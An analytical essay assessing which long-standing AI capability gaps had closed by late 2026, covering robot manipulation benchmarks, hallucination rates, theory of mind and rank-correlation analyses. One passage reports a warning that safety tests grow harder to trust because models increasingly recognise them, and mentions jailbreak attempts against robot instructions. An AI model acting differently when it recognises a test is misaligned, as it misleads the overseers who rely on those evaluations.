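Driverless taxis are probably the most demanding everyday use of machine perception. Waymo, Google's sister company, operated in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that put many traffic lights out. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but some sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. So many requests came in at once that cars waited for answers and blocked junctions. Brooks sees this as proof that the cars still depend on people. It also shows that they could handle most of an unusual situation, so the need for machine perception is partly met.

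The most informative test of manipulation is RoboDojo, which Chen, Chen and colleagues used to compare 30 robot control systems (*RoboDojo*, 2026). It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, such as stacking bowls and hanging up mugs. Expert operators did the same tasks by remote control, which shows what the robots' bodies can do. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reports a much better simulation result from December.

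Other researchers trained and tested robots on narrower sets of tasks. *HEIR* (2026) covers picking up and placing household objects, and *RxBrain* (2026) covers three chores, with 100 attempts at each. In November, Parada announced DeepMind's most capable robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which the model helped a humanoid robot sort metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines.

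| Test | Best robot system | People controlling the robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, simulated, July 2026 (Chen and colleagues) | 8.8% | 76% |
| RoboDojo, simulated, about 1 December 2026 (环球网) | 36% | Not retested |
| RoboDojo, real robots, July 2026 (Chen and colleagues) | 12.8% | 100% |
| Moving household objects (*HEIR*) | 68% | No comparison |
| Setting a table (*RxBrain*) | 97% | No comparison |
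| Folding and storing glasses (*RxBrain*) | 95% | No comparison |
| Picking up rubbish (*RxBrain*) | 68% | No comparison |
| Sorting car parts (凤凰网科技) | 96% | No comparison |

The human operators had at least 1,000 hours of practice and had helped to create the training data, so they were not typical. But their scores show that the robots' arms and grippers were good enough for most of the tasks and the systems controlling them were the main problem. Brooks made the same point in 2018 with his plastic grabber.

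Robots do well when the task and surroundings match their training. Changing the background, lighting and clutter cut the average score of July's leading system in simulation from 22 points to 1.6. The best system on real robots stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten but never hung up the mugs, capped a pen or plugged in a charger. On simulated tasks that tested whether robots could follow unrestricted instructions, every system succeeded less than 2% of the time, while people succeeded 80% of the time. The HEIR researchers learned little from testing existing open models in ordinary homes without extra training, because the models often failed so badly.

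DeepMind's figures are harder to judge. The company tested the new model on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before. But it didn't say how many times the robot had tried the factory job or how fast it worked.

Brooks has scored his own predictions every year since 2018. In January 2026 he wrote that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, but progress on hands with fingers had been very slow. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His main reason is that developers collect the wrong data and train robots like characters in a video game, ignoring the forces and inertia of real bodies.

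In mid-2026, Brooks declared two of his predictions correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that, before 2028, no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them out of bed and washing them, and no robot would regularly carry packages from a van into a house. He knew of no reliable demonstration of even one of the care tasks. He also hadn't seen any laboratory robot get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps, and he complained that the homes in humanoid robot videos were "movie sets".

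Brooks judges these predictions himself, and he has his own robot companies. A prediction that something won't happen before a certain year is also likely to hold whenever progress is slow. But a single convincing demonstration could disprove the failures he describes, and RoboDojo supports what he says about unfamiliar surroundings.

Other roboticists are more hopeful. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* quotes the researcher Chris Paxton, who disagreed with Brooks's 2025 essay attacking the plans for humanoid robots. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) compares the field to language models, which took five years to get from GPT-3 to capable coding agents. He considers Google's RT-2, from July 2023, to be robotics' equivalent of GPT-3, so the same pace would bring capable robots in about 2028. The rise from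 9% to 36% on RoboDojo in five months fits this view better than Brooks's. Videos are poor evidence for either side because a viewer may be seeing the one success in 100 attempts, as Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

The manipulation gap is still open. Brooks asked for the general dexterity of a six-year-old, but people still have to prepare robots for each kind of job. In October the company Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how developers upload their own data and train the model further for their own application.

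### The other five gaps

The gap in language understanding has largely closed. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) say that language models match or outperform people on many language tasks, but that small changes which wouldn't bother a person can still disrupt the models on many mental tasks. Brooks goes further and argues that a language model only produces something that sounds like an answer. When he first used ChatGPT, its answer relied on functions in Apple's software that did not exist, and it acknowledged this only when he asked for the documentation. That is a serious fault, but the program had understood his question. Marcus, Brooks and Russell asked for machines that could follow grammar, fill in what writers leave out and learn from a text, and the best models now do all of these in ordinary use.

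The gap in understanding other minds has partly closed. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, though it had trouble recognising social blunders. A year earlier, Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote Lake's list, had shown that small changes to such tests could make a model fail. In one example, a model correctly said that someone who sees only the "chocolate" label on a bag of popcorn will expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Newer models probably avoid this mistake. The tests are still mostly short written stories, while Brooks wanted a robot that could live with someone for years. He doesn't expect any robot before 2050 to understand people as a six-year-old does.

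The gap in curiosity and self-chosen tasks has also partly closed. In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play Minecraft by proposing its own next task, writing a program to do it and saving the programs that worked. This is close to what Sutton and Barto wanted, except that people had told the model to discover as many different things as possible. Akinrele and colleagues likewise criticize newer agents for depending on goals from outside. This may be partly a choice by developers, since few customers want an assistant that picks its own projects. As a result, there is little evidence about what a model would find worth learning if nobody gave it a goal.

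The demands for transparency, reliability and safety have not been met, although some measures have improved. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly. The two programs compared earlier both knew 70 answers out of 100, but the one that always guessed would have a rate of 100% and the one that usually admitted ignorance 17%. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. Argon also resisted 99.5% of attempts to trick it into giving a robot unsafe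 instructions, up from 82% for an earlier model, according to 凤凰网科技. But Bengio and colleagues warn that safety tests are becoming harder to trust because models increasingly recognise them. Developers also can't fully explain how their models reach an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers said that their best method for tracing a model's reasoning gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs they tried. No laboratory can offer the kind of guarantees Marcus wanted, which engineers have for aircraft parts.

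Language models partly meet McCarthy's logical requirements, without any explicit logic. Anyone can now add a sentence about oars to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and have a model consider it, with no "education by brain surgery". Knowing when to give up a conclusion is harder. Bryan Wilie and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models on this in *Belief Revision*, using problems like one from psychology. In that problem, Anna will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and she has one. It seems to follow that she will study late, but the conclusion is no longer certain if someone adds that she will do so only if the library stays open. Models often kept the conclusion anyway, and those that were better at revising conclusions also tended to revise ones they should have kept. McCarthy's penguin example requires the same judgment about which facts matter. The models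 in this test are now old, and the systems that do best on ARC-AGI-3 regularly correct their rules when a prediction fails. Akinrele and colleagues still consider such revision unreliable. Both views may be right, since a game shows immediately that a rule is wrong, while a mistaken belief in conversation can go uncontradicted for a long time.

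## Whether agreement went with difficulty

Five of the ten contested gaps have largely closed, but none of the three widely named ones have. That looks like evidence that the gaps researchers agreed on were harder. The table below sorts all thirteen gaps by how many lists named them and by verdict. Three gaps (common sense and world models, learning, and perception and manipulation) have parts with different verdicts, so each counts as partly met.

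| Lists naming the gap | Largely met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Common sense and world models | |
| 4 | | Learning that carries over; planning | |
| 3 | Compositionality; language | | |
| 2 | Cause and effect; metareasoning | Other minds | Transparency, reliability and safety |
| 1 | Writing programs | Perception and manipulation; curiosity; McCarthy's logical requirements | |

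Chance could easily produce this pattern. There are 286 ways to pick three of the thirteen gaps, and 56 of them include none of the five that were largely met. So even if agreement had nothing to do with difficulty, there would be about a 20% chance that none of the three widely named gaps was largely met.

### Comparing the gaps in pairs

Dividing the gaps into widely named and contested also discards information, because it treats a gap with three marks like a gap with one. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, uses the whole order by comparing the gaps two at a time. Planning appeared on more lists than cause and effect did, but cause and effect has the better verdict, so this pair suggests that agreement went with difficulty. Compositionality appeared on more lists than other minds did and also has the better verdict, so this pair suggests the opposite.

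Thirteen rows make 78 pairs. In 39 of them, the two gaps have the same verdict or the same number of lists, so they favour neither side. Of the other 39, 19 suggest that agreement went with ease (*E*) and 20 that it went with difficulty (*D*). The correlation also allows for ties. The two gaps have the same number of lists in 14 pairs and the same verdict in 31, which gives:

τ = (*E* − *D*) / √((78 − 14)(78 − 31)) = (19 − 20) / 54.8 = −0.02

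The result is almost exactly zero. A value near +1 would mean that the gaps named on more lists had closed further, and a value near −1 would mean that they had closed less.

This doesn't prove that there is no relationship. Randomly shuffling the thirteen verdicts would give a correlation between about −0.5 and +0.5 in 95% of cases, so a moderately strong relationship could easily go unnoticed. Changing just one verdict, on common sense and world models, to largely met would also raise the correlation to +0.18.

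Other reasonable ways of counting give quite different answers.

| Way of counting | Rows | Pairs suggesting ease | Pairs suggesting difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Named" marks only | 13 | 19 | 20 | −0.02 |
| Few-example and continual learning separated | 14 | 31 | 16 | +0.23 |
| All three mixed rows separated | 16 | 48 | 15 | +0.38 |
| "Implied" marks included | 13 | 9 | 25 | −0.30 |
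| Lake's team, Marcus and Brooks merged into one source | 13 | 11 | 22 | −0.22 |

Separating the two kinds of learning changes the sign of the correlation, because four lists named few-example learning, a gap that has largely closed, and only one named continual learning, which remains open. Separating the other two mixed rows makes the correlation stronger. Five lists named common-sense knowledge, four named the ability to predict, and only Brooks named perception and manipulation. With all three rows separated, the gaps still open are continual learning, manipulation, and the combined entry for transparency, reliability and safety, and at most two lists named each one. Even so, random shuffling would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eleven.

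Including the implied marks shifts the result in the opposite direction. Half of the imbalance comes from the gap in writing programs, which only Brooks mentioned and which has largely closed. All five correlations are within the range that chance would produce, and they differ in direction.

### Breadth, hindsight and shared reading

Breadth makes the widely named gaps look harder than they were. If each ability had an independent 70% chance of closing by 2026, a gap consisting of one ability would have a 70% chance of closing completely, but a gap consisting of three would have only a 34% chance (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Separating the mixed rows removes some of this bias, which is a good reason to give that version more weight than the first.

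Hindsight is harder to remove, because anyone who grades these gaps in 2026 already knows what models can do and may set the standards to match. The verdict on common sense covers questions in text, where models do best, but Brooks's care robot would need common sense around the house. Separating the two kinds of learning is less likely to reflect hindsight, because Sutton and Barto had already listed them as different issues in 2018.

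Another grader could also reach very different verdicts. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 essay, says large language models have made "no progress" on problems including hierarchical planning, continual learning, data efficiency and generalisation. If learning and planning both counted as not met, the correlation in the thirteen-row version would fall from −0.02 to −0.15.

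The authors read one another's work, which affects the count of lists but not the verdicts. Merging the three most closely linked lists lowers the correlation to −0.22, mainly because compositionality, a gap that has largely closed, is then counted once instead of three times.

### A grading by other people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) graded AI against a theory of human abilities rather than against the old lists. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. The paper took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people, and made each worth up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

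Eight of the gaps have a fairly close match among their tests.

| Gap | Verdict for late 2026 | Matching test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Largely met | Everyday knowledge | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Language | Largely met | Reading and writing | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Few-example learning | Largely met | Finding rules and adapting to feedback | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Planning | Partly met | Planning | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
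| Other minds | Partly met | Theory of mind | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Perception | Partly met | Visual perception | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Continual learning | Not met | Storing long-term memories | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Transparency, reliability and safety | Not met | Avoiding invented facts | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The two gradings agree on five of the eight. They differ on planning and theory of mind because the tests are much easier than what the lists described. In the planning example, the task is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights. In the theory of mind example, the task is to judge whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy.

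The grading of few-example learning is probably just out of date. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, suspected that much of GPT-5's trouble with the puzzles was visual. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, though only with OpenAI's own software, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

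The scores also provide a test because nobody assigned them with the gap lists in mind. GPT-5's share of the available points on each of the eight gaps has a rank correlation of +0.44 with the number of lists that named the gap. Gaps that more lists named tended to have closed further, but with only eight gaps, chance alone could produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and +0.6. The grading also isn't fully independent, because Marcus is one of its 33 authors.

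In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The nearest thing to an update is Todd's informal assessment in *Do we already have AGI?*. He expected GPT-5.4 to do better when it ran inside agent software, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. That improvement would come from the kind of workaround where a model makes up for having no lasting memory by keeping a very long text in view. Hendrycks and colleagues called this a "capability contortion" and thought it would not scale to jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

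Khoja and Hiscott also thought ordinary engineering would probably be enough to close every remaining gap except continual learning, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Only Sutton and Barto had named continual learning. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident of his forecast of a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028.

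### Four other explanations

If agreement predicts so little, four other factors may explain which gaps closed: whether people had written the skill down in large amounts of text, whether a program could check success, whether the skill needs senses or movement, and whether the system has to change after training. These factors apply to particular abilities, so the next table splits the rows that combine several.

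| Gap | Verdict | Plentiful text | Program can check | Senses or movement | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Largely met | yes | no | no | no |
| World models | Partly met | no | yes | yes | no |
| Few-example learning | Largely met | yes | yes | no | no |
| Continual learning | Not met | no | no | no | yes |
| Planning | Partly met | yes | no | no | no |
| Cause and effect | Largely met | yes | yes | no | no |
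| Compositionality | Largely met | yes | yes | no | no |
| Language | Largely met | yes | no | no | no |
| Metareasoning | Largely met | no | yes | no | no |
| Other minds | Partly met | yes | no | no | no |
| Perception | Partly met | no | yes | yes | no |
| Manipulation | Not met | no | yes | yes | no |
| Curiosity | Partly met | no | no | no | no |
| Writing programs | Largely met | yes | yes | no | no |
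| Transparency, reliability and safety | Not met | no | no | no | no |
| McCarthy's logical requirements | Partly met | yes | no | no | no |

A "yes" for text or checking predicts that a gap has largely closed, and a "yes" in either of the last two columns predicts that it hasn't. Seven of the sixteen gaps have largely closed, so always guessing "not closed" would be right nine times. Predicting from agreement is no more accurate, since the rule that widely named gaps were harder is right seven times and the opposite rule nine times.

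The **plentiful text** explanation fits twelve gaps. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives an economist's version, in which cheaper computing and better algorithms help with every task alike, so differences between tasks may come from how much data each one has. The explanation doesn't fit metareasoning. People usually publish their solutions without the false starts, but models still learned to manage their thinking, largely through reinforcement learning. It also doesn't fit planning, other minds or McCarthy's logical requirements, which models have only partly mastered even though people write about plans, motives and changes of mind all the time.

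**Automatic checking.** In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner explains how reinforcement learning differs from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Running a program's tests costs almost nothing, but *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) points out that judging answers in fields such as healthcare takes experts or another model, which makes large-scale training expensive.

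The checking explanation fits eleven gaps, including metareasoning. It also explains why planning is only partly met, since models plan best where a program can score the result. But it does not fit common sense and language, which largely closed even though no program can check whether a reply was sensible. Predicting the next word is itself a task with automatic checking, but if that counts, nearly everything in text is checkable and the explanation becomes the same as the first one.

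Ease of checking also fails as an explanation for world models, perception and manipulation. A simulator can tell whether a robot has hung up a mug, but robots still have trouble doing it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores 17,893 job tasks by how well they suit reinforcement learning, accounts for this with a separate test of physical feasibility, and the 43.9% of tasks that fail it score zero. Among the rest, the most common obstacles are varied inputs and results that are hard to verify.

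**Senses and movement.** The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. In his account, perception and movement had about a billion years to develop, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seems hard because people aren't good at it yet.

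AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox, and argues that it seems true because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Gap lists can't test this, because almost everything on them is something that people could do and machines couldn't. They can only show whether the physical gaps stayed open longer than the rest.

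On that narrower question, the explanation is right about ten gaps. It correctly predicts that world models, perception and manipulation would not largely close, but it does not cover the six other gaps that remain at least partly open. The broader version of the paradox, that whatever people find easy is hard for machines, does worse because it wrongly predicts that common sense and ordinary language would still be missing.

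Movement alone may not be the obstacle either. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes humanoid robots performing a synchronised martial arts routine with people in February 2026. Such a routine can be planned in advance, unlike the handling of unfamiliar objects. Much of what people know about handling things is also never written down. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026), a neuroscience student who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice says of a good operation, "You go based on vibes." Manipulation may have stayed open because it is physical, because the knowledge it requires is unwritten, or both, and the table can't show which.

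**Change after training.** This explanation is right about only eight gaps, fewer than guessing "not closed" every time, because it applies to only one gap, continual learning. Akinrele and colleagues suggest a broader version, that today's systems lack beliefs and goals that last from one task to the next and change with experience. This version would also cover curiosity and McCarthy's logical requirements, and would be right about ten gaps. Few-example learning is an awkward case for the explanation because it seemed to require changes to the weights until in-context learning made them unnecessary.

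Text and checking do best, and they work better together than separately.

| Plentiful text or automatic checking | Gaps | Largely met |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Only one | 9 | 3 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 |

These results deserve some suspicion. Assigning the same number of "yes" answers at random would match the text explanation's score about one time in eighteen, but text is the best of four explanations, and whoever gave the answers knew which gaps had closed. Several answers could reasonably be reversed. If people's false starts count as plentiful text, for example because programmers discuss them on public forums, the text explanation would be right about thirteen gaps. If stories count as a poor record of how people think, it would also be right about the other-minds gap. A fairer test would classify the gaps that are still open, before anyone knows which will close next.
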